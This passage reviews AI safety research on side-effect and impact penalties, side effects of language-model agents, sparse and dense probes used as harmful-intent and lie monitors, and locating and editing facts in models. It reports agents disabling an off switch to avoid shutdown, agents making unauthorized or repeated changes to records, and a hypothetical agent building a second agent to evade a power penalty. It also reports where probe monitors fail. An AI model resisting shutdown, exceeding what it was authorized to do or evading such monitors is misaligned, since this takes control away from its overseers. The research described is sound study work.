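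Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a penalty that would restrain even a superintelligent AI. Their baseline is the world where the AI is never switched on. They propose describing the world by millions or billions of quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities match, which they call coarse graining. They argue that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities.

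This proposal measures many effects at once, so nobody has to guess which variable will reveal the damage. It does assume that an acceptable plan leaves nearly all of them as they would have been. One version of the penalty is

R = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

where V is a complete list of values for all the variables, and the maximum is over all such lists.

Taking the maximum over complete lists makes this version very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low if the AI stays off. Every list has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the AI forces 900 of the variables to be high, the most likely lists still have a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so the penalty is negligible unless its weight is extremely large. Adding up the absolute differences over all lists would give almost 2, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein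 mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such proposals, uses the largest change in any one variable. This measure would be large for the 900 forced variables but very small for 1,000 shifts of 0.01.

Small impacts can also add up across several AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid. One computes the horizontal aim and the other the vertical, and each considers only the worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so each AI measures its own output as low impact, but the two outputs together save the Earth. A series of low-impact AIs could do great harm in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they describe this as a patch rather than a general solution.

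### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by which states the agent can still reach. In a deterministic world, the reachability of state x from state s is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, reachability is 0. The simplest penalty, unreachability, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty of 1, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

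Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, and |S| is the number of states.

Suppose a world consists of ten vases that the agent can break but not repair, and let γ = 1. There are 1,024 combinations of broken and intact vases, all reachable at the start. Breaking one vase puts 512 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. Relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from many, but the later vases add almost nothing to the penalty. A broken vase is a sparse change in a list of objects but a dense one in a list of reachable states, where it affects half of the entries. The 1,000 small shifts would add no penalty at γ = 1 if the agent could undo them.

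Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and deviation measures in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, with 20 random seeds each. They scaled the results so that 1 represents the desired behavior and 0 represents the unsafe behavior.

| World | Unsafe behavior | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | The agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. | Relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and near 1 with the other two. No penalty scored 0.8. |
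| Vase | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break. | Discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline and did well with the other two. |
| Box | The agent pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, instead of pushing it aside. | Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. Relative reachability scored near 1 with every baseline. |

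The sushi result is an example of interference. The agent prevents the meal because an eaten dish is an irreversible change from the starting state. The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway, but it can cause offsetting, as in the vase world. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, which the agent can remove by letting the vase break. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, at the step when the agent collects the reward, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue later.

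Krakovna and colleagues gave the penalties an advantage by tuning their weights with information a real designer would not have. For each penalty and world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored highest on a measure that included safety. The results therefore show that a suitable weight exists in these worlds, but not that someone could find it without already knowing how to score side effects. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

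### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare taking an action a with doing nothing, written ∅. Averaged over n auxiliary goals, the penalty is

d = (1/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after that step. The original version divides the sum by the agent's total ability to pursue the goals instead of by n.

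The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost anything. Krakovna and colleagues found evidence for this choice in a world with an off switch, where agents with the inaction baseline disabled the switch if the penalty covered only losses, but not if it covered all changes. However, penalizing gains can also discourage improvements.

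For the auxiliary goals in the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 such goals by default, but five were enough in the world where they varied the number. They reason that if the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, they would have needed an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "avoid side effects".

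AUP therefore depends on damage being dense in the basis of goals. If a side effect alters the prospects of 90% of random goals, a penalty that uses one such goal has a 90% chance of detecting it. If it alters only one goal in 1,000, a penalty that uses thirty goals has about a 3% chance. Breaking a factory's main machine presumably affects most goals, while deleting one person's only copy of a photograph may affect very few.

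One of the gridworlds showed that a one-step comparison can also miss delayed effects. The agent could avoid shutdown by disabling an off switch within the first two steps. If it did nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so the one-step comparison found little difference between disabling the switch immediately and waiting. The penalty for disabling the switch was only 1 before scaling, and the agent disabled it. If the comparison had been between survival and shutdown, the penalty would have been 250. A longer simulated comparison can capture such effects, but it requires a model of the world.

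### SafeLife

The gridworlds had at most dozens of states and usually one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. It earns nothing for fragile green patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs them. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

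Because random patterns differ from run to run, the score averages each cell over 1,000 time steps, once after the agent has acted and once in a run without the agent. It then computes the smallest total movement of cells that would turn one average into the other.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. This is an L0 count in the basis of cells. On still levels it helped somewhat. In the removal task, a weight of 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the maximum possible, while task performance fell from 0.76 to 0.70. On removal levels with spawners, the penalty backfired:

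| Weight λ | Task performance | Disturbance of green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The agent with no penalty left the random patterns essentially alone, since a yellow score of about 0.1 is sampling noise. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent destroyed new yellow cells as they appeared because each one departed from the starting state. This is the same interference as in the sushi world. At a weight of 1.5, the agent stopped damaging anything but also did almost none of its task.

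Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife with only one auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a network that here compressed each view of the grid into one number, and they made that number the auxiliary reward. The agent learned to pursue this reward for a million steps and then trained on its real task, with a penalty for changing its ability to raise the number. The results, compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, were:

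| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Penalizing changed cells led to fewer side effects than AUP in the removal task and in the building task with more green cells, but the agent earned less reward. Those levels are static, so the number of changed cells is close to the side-effect score. On levels with spawners, the agent under that penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP worked on the spawner levels because its stepwise baseline does not penalize the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

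Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve. Other results fit this explanation less well. They were surprised that four or eight goals worked worse than one, since more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The single goal was also not fully arbitrary, because the autoencoder had learned it from the structure of the levels. When they used a random weighting of the view instead, side effects fell by 48% on the levels with spawners and little or not at all elsewhere. In the main comparison, they tested agents on the training levels.

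### Chaos, baselines and weights

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate the problem of chaotic effects with an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, a different candidate wins. They argue that the penalty should compare probabilities estimated before the election. If the AI can't predict which candidate the breakfast will help, each candidate's chance of winning is about the same with or without the AI, so the AI's impact is low.

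Lindner and colleagues also favor comparing probabilities, but point out that better prediction makes the problem worse. An agent that foresees the distant effects of every step will find that all its actions have a large impact. A high weight on the penalty then stops it from acting, and a low weight may fail to restrain it. Weakening the agent's predictions is not a good remedy, because it needs them to avoid harm. The reply about the election therefore works best for an AI that can't foresee much, which is not the kind that most worried Armstrong and Levinstein.

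The stepwise baseline has its own problems. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside while driving, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but they know of no way to define such a default for every task.

Some offsetting is also desirable. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which would let the wind knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the future broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward does not reduce the penalty. The researchers suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of finishing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from side effects of the steps taken to finish it, which the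 agent may undo. This requires a known causal graph and a task with a definite end.

The weight is hard to set safely. The obvious procedure is to start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million steps of inaction, the next reduction could skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behavior. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee is much less useful for a catastrophe that can happen only once than for mistakes an agent can make many times.

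### Whether impact depends on human values

The most basic objection is that nobody can judge which changes are large without specifying what people care about. Naiff and Goel recount an argument about an AI whose actions slightly alter the Earth's motion, which over a billion years would shift the orbits of the planets. If impact meant the amount of matter displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Lindner and colleagues give the more practical example of a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of its waste. The controller would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more harmless oxygen, and no choice of the penalty weight λ would correct this.

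Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on values but argue that it is easier to learn than values are. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it has a large impact. Overestimating an impact usually makes an AI less useful, not more dangerous, so a designer could take the highest estimate that anyone gives. The penalty can also use a proxy for what people value. If the Moon disappeared, almost everything people care about would change, so a penalty on moving the Moon is useful even if nobody values the Moon for itself. This reply is good for extreme events but weaker for everyday work, where nearly any action is important to someone and using the highest estimate would forbid most actions.

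AUP and relative reachability both measure what the *agent* can do, so AUP's random goals may not avoid the objection, even though nobody has to choose them for their value. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful agent could do enormous damage and still be able to reach the states it could reach before. AUP's penalty on gains is meant to keep the agent from becoming that powerful, but the agent might evade it by building a second agent to gain the power instead. A penalty on changes to the outside world, such as coarse graining, does not have this loophole.

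### Asking about a few features

Another approach is to forbid every change that a person has not approved. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it may not, and those it is unsure about. The agent treats the uncertain features as locked. This amounts to an L0 penalty with infinite weight, so a shift of 0.01 in a locked feature is as unacceptable as a broken vase.

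In their example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The others involve opening a door and either moving one of two boxes or taking a longer path around them. The robot works out its best route for different combinations of features it is not allowed to change. A feature is relevant only if at least one of these routes changes it. The carpet, the door and the two boxes are therefore relevant, while a third box and another door are not.

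The robot may then ask one question about at most k of the relevant features. It chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is how much better it could have done by asking a different question of the same size, given the least favorable facts about what the user allows. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the robot knows of no safe route. The robot then tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

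The querying method avoids choosing λ and gets information about values directly from the user, but it relies on sparsity more heavily than AUP does. In the worst case, the number of plans to compute doubles with each relevant feature, and the user has to answer for every feature that a plan would change. A plan that shifts 1,000 features slightly would need 1,000 permissions. The robot also needs a complete model of the world and a list of its features, so it can't ask about damage to anything not on the list.

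### Unintended changes by language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which measures side effects in language models that use software tools. It has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized. The benchmark replays the agent's actions and counts any other change to the records as collateral damage. If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email, for example, the agent should not also comment on a linked internal ticket.

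Eleven models attempted every task once and made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though newer models have since replaced several of the eleven. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included unauthorized changes, but that figure covers ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two emails fit the description. For these, the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met and counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorized changes.

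The damage was sparse in the basis of tool actions. The 337 runs with violations contained 421 unauthorized changes, or about 1.25 each. SABench does not rate how serious each change is, but it separately reports changes visible outside the organization, which occurred in 7.6% of all runs. Its lists of permitted changes resemble the querying method's locked features, with the permissions written in advance. Three human reviewers agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78 changes for which they reached a clear majority, so people can draw such boundaries fairly consistently for office work. Instructing agents to ask for confirmation reduced violations by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. Impact penalties with high weights had a similar drawback in SafeLife.

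Reversibility has also reappeared in tools for these agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system that blocks hard-to-reverse actions, and a common interface standard that lets developers add advisory labels marking a tool as read-only or destructive. The same paper cites a finding that leading agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. Sending a payment twice can be expensive even though it adds only one change.

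Counting changes to records misses any harm that comes from reading them. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) presents puzzles in which an agent can travel back in time and alter an event, but can't contradict any record it has read. In one puzzle, looking at the wrong photograph first lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%. Across the 30 puzzles with a record that was best left unread, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read that record in 56% of episodes and succeeded in 67%, compared with 91% for the best strategy. When a note under each record stated what the agent could no longer change after reading it, the model never read the harmful record and matched the best strategy. Reading doesn't change any records, so a count of changes like SABench's would be zero, but a measure of lost options could detect the harm.

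## Prediction tests of sparse and dense probes

One direct way to test whether a language model represents a concept sparsely is to predict the concept from the model's activations. If the concept is concentrated in a few units, a classifier that uses only those units should be about as accurate as one that uses them all. This holds for some concepts and some neurons. When the units are sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, dense probes have usually predicted better, even with little training data or on unfamiliar text, the conditions in which sparsity was expected to help most. Sparse probes have been more useful for exposing flaws in datasets.

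### Training a k-sparse probe

To build a k-sparse probe for French, researchers run a model on labeled French and non-French text and record the activations. They then score each unit, for example by the difference between its average activation on the two kinds of text. A unit that averages 2.0 on French and 0.1 elsewhere scores 1.9. The k highest-scoring units become the inputs to a logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Researchers measure its accuracy on new text and repeat the process for other values of k. A dense probe is the same kind of classifier, but it uses every unit.

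Scoring neurons one at a time can select redundant ones, because two neurons that carry the same information will both rank highly. Gurnee and colleagues, who proposed the method for language models in 2023, also fitted a probe on 256 neurons, then repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights and refitted it until one neuron was left. They probed seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties of text. Their main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the probe flags).

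Some single neurons were very good predictors. One was active almost only on French text, and another responded to the keyword "return" only in Go code. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the increase was only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore predict very well whether text is French even when the model barely depends on that neuron.

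Detecting other concepts took several neurons. Three neurons in one layer responded more to "social security" than to either word in other phrases, but each also responded to many unrelated inputs. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations the researchers observed. Superposition predicts this pattern, and the study found the most signs of superposition in early layers.

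However, accuracy can rise with k even without superposition. A probe for athletes might need several neurons because each responds to a different sport. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons because one tracks whether a person is alive, another gender and the third soccer.

The score also depends on the negative examples. One neuron identified scientific paper titles with an F1 above 0.95 when the negative examples were random words, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare in random text to lower the score.

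### Testing sparse autoencoder latents

If superposition spreads concepts across many neurons, SAE latents should be better inputs to a sparse probe than single neurons are. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents would also be less able to fit noise. The lasso theorems are another reason to expect an advantage when data are scarce.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods, including decision trees and a small neural network.

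The tests measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

With many SAE probes to choose from, the best will sometimes beat a baseline by luck. The researchers therefore measured the gain from adding SAE probes to an existing set of methods. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes in the set and once without. This selection method doesn't work if the validation data are misleading, so for label noise and distribution shift they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

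| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | No average gain over logistic regression |
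| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

One distribution-shift task, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how a sparse probe can fail. A single latent detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. Across the languages they tried, the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Removing the probe's less relevant latents raised its AUC on the translated text by only 0.024, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

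Better SAEs might eventually close the gap, but progress through 2024 was slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. The 113 tasks have since become part of a standard SAE benchmark. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, for one SAE, average accuracy on these tasks rises from 76.5% with one latent to 81.0% with five, so one latent is often not enough even in a basis designed for sparsity.

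### How the apparent advantage shrank

The two lead authors had been more hopeful in an earlier blog post, *SAE Probing*. On more than 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. At high levels of label noise, they did so on over 60% of tasks. After expanding the study, the authors added a note that their results were now "substantially more negative".

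Part of the change came from a stronger baseline for reading whole prompts. Most probes in the study read only the activation at the last token, but the evidence for a concept may be anywhere in the text. Max-pooling instead takes each latent's highest value across all tokens. On a sample of the tasks, this raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%.

Max-pooling the raw activations is a poor comparison, because single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a dense probe that learns where to look. Its output is

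Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = softmaxₜ(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, q determines how much weight each token receives, and v detects the concept. The softmax produces positive weights that add up to 1. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

Weak baselines may explain other positive results. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and point to one that favored SAE classifiers but compared them only with last-token baselines. They caution that the studies also differ in models, data and classifiers, so the disagreement can't be attributed entirely to the baselines.

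### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for a more safety-relevant concept, whether a user intends harm. They expected sparse SAE probes to generalize better than dense ones because a dense probe can pick up many subtle spurious correlations in its training data.

Their training set combined harmful requests with ordinary ones. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They also included innocuous tasks that used harmful text, such as counting its words. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocuous tasks, such as listing synonyms for key words.

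A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fit it and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Some of the loss came from information missing from the SAE's reconstruction. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and similar failures elsewhere.

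Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The SAE may also represent spurious cues just as cleanly as real ones, in which case sparsity would not make a probe more likely to use the real ones.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalize better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. Neel Nanda, a coauthor of the DeepMind work, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it still counts against SAEs if dense probes find it and SAEs don't. Marks is right that the result can't show which part of the method failed, but Nanda's point matters more to someone choosing a monitor.

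### Replications and counterexamples

A larger test on malicious prompts agreed with DeepMind's. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 18 datasets of ordinary and malicious prompts and tested each probe on a dataset it had not been trained on. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on raw activations had an AUC of 0.912, and a probe on SAE latents had an AUC of 0.838. The raw probe used layer 31 and the SAE probe used layer 27, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because raw probes were about equally accurate at both layers.

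Dense probes also have limits. Fomin's raw probe had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but much of this apparent skill did not transfer to other datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. DeepMind's near-perfect score may therefore not carry over to other data.

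Other comparisons are less one-sided. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested probes that detect whether a question can be answered. Dense probes did better within a domain, but both kinds had mixed results on other domains. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE probes that detect personal data for Rakuten's AI agents. These probes generalized from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. This is a rare success in a working product, although Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method.

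Computing the sparse code differently partly reversed this result. An SAE's encoder produces a code in a single pass, whereas *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) searched for a good code for each input, which takes more computation. On eight text datasets, probes on these codes beat probes on raw activations, while probes on SAE codes at best matched the raw-activation probes. Some of the deficit may therefore come from the SAE's encoder, and a better sparse code could still help. However, the datasets contained no distribution shift, so this result does not address the failure DeepMind found.

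### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty can make a latent miss cases of the concept it seems to represent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption. It happens when one concept implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S".

Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions a and b, each of length 1, so that the activation for "short" is a + b. The SAE can represent it in two ways:

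| | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | 1, along a | 1, along b | 2 | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1.41, along (a + b)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but absorption has the lower penalty under either norm. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* shows that partial absorption also lowers the penalty, which keeps pushing training toward full absorption.

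Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on synthetic data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one concept, present in 5% of examples, occur only together with another that was present in 25%. The latent for the more common concept stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the common concept's occurrences.

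They found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was not active on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to a dense "starts with S" probe as latent 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the first-letter signal.

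Removing latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent. Removing only the part of latent 1085's direction that didn't line up with the dense probe had no significant effect.

A one-latent probe for the letter S will therefore miss "short". Adding latent 1085 fixes the error for that word but not for any other absorbed word, each of which may need its own latent. A dense probe avoids the problem because it detects the "starts with S" direction regardless of which latent supplies it. All the SAEs in the study, including hundreds released by other researchers, showed absorption, and none matched the dense probe.

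A latent that responds to most lies could miss one kind that has its own latent. Unlike with first letters, an auditor has no known correct answers to use to check which cases the latent misses.

Matryoshka SAEs are a partial remedy. Their training requires the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, so gaps in a general latent increase the reconstruction error. They still don't match dense probes, even on synthetic data whose true concepts are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a Matryoshka design was the best SAE, with an F1 of about 0.88, while dense probes averaged 0.974.

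### Inspecting a classifier

Defenders of sparse probes value them more for readability than for accuracy. A sparse probe uses a few latents that a person can look up, whereas a dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights on coordinates that mean little individually.

This has exposed errors. In an early version of DeepMind's dataset, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. The dense probe therefore benefited from a cleanup that SAEs had made possible, so the comparison understates how useful SAEs are.

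Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a period. Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and its output often differed from the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammar judgments. A majority vote of three language models differed from CoLA's labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote much more often than a dense probe did.

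The researchers found the same flaws with simpler methods once they knew to try them. They ran the dense ChatGPT probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it too responded most to punctuation. The dense grammar probe also picked out mislabeled sentences. Latents still have a practical advantage, because public websites already show what each one responds to, and a sparse probe separates several cues that a dense probe blends. But this advantage depends on automatic descriptions, which can be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, though its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

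Fomin used latents to look for cues that identify a dataset rather than an attack. He retrained the classifier with each dataset left out and checked which latents lost their weight or changed sign. Between 28% and 44% of the top latents did so, depending on the model. These unstable latents are a useful warning, but *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) points out that Fomin found they did not cause the probes' drop in accuracy on new datasets.

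Marks proposes a fairer test of readability, in which people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues used this method to remove a gender cue from a classifier of professional biographies, without any data labeled by gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task. The approach would be most valuable where no such shortcut exists, but there is little evidence yet from such cases.

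### Presence and use

Any successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use that information, or may use it through units that the probe ignores.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap for a dense probe that detects truth in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They ranked the latents of an SAE by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents.

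They then removed small sets of latents and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing latents that ranked high in both rankings changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Yet the probe-only latents moved the probe's score almost five times as much as the shared ones did.

The first of these figures is partly a result of selection, since the researchers had picked the shared latents for their influence on the answer. When they chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. Removing the shared latents mostly pushed the model toward answering "false" rather than making it more honest. In a run with 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way.

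## Intervention tests of localized model edits

Intervention tests, unlike probes, change part of a network and measure the effect on its output. Researchers have used them to find where a model seems to store a fact, then rewritten the fact there. Edits to a single layer change a model's answers, but they work about as well in layers where the tests find little sign of the fact. The old knowledge also often survives the edit, which matters most when the aim is to delete it.

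### Causal tracing

The best-known method for locating facts is causal tracing, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
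3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but reset one activation, at one layer and one token, to its value from the clean run.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after the activation is restored. The noise then has a total effect of 0.85, and restoring the activation has an indirect effect of 0.40. That activation carried enough information about the subject for the rest of the network to partly recover the answer.

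Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Activations just before the answer had strong effects, as expected. More surprisingly, so did activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the activation at that token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

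Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to where it is used. This hypothesis assumes sparsity over block types, layers and tokens. But the evidence is an average over many facts, and the effect for an individual fact can peak somewhere else.

### The ROME and MEMIT edits

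If an MLP block looks up facts, one should be able to change a fact by changing that block's weights. ROME (rank-one model editing) treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the vector of neuron activations that a subject produces, and a value is the vector that the block then adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME replaces W with

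Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- k\* is the key for "Space Needle", averaged over several short texts that end with the name.
- v\* is the new value. An optimizer searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its other predictions about the Space Needle as little as possible.
- C records how keys vary and overlap in ordinary text, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia.
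- Λ is the gap between the new value and the old output, Wk\*, divided by a number that gives the update the right size.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if the two keys have little in common. If C were the identity matrix and both keys had length 1, the output for a key with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to k\* would change by 10% as much as the output for k\*.

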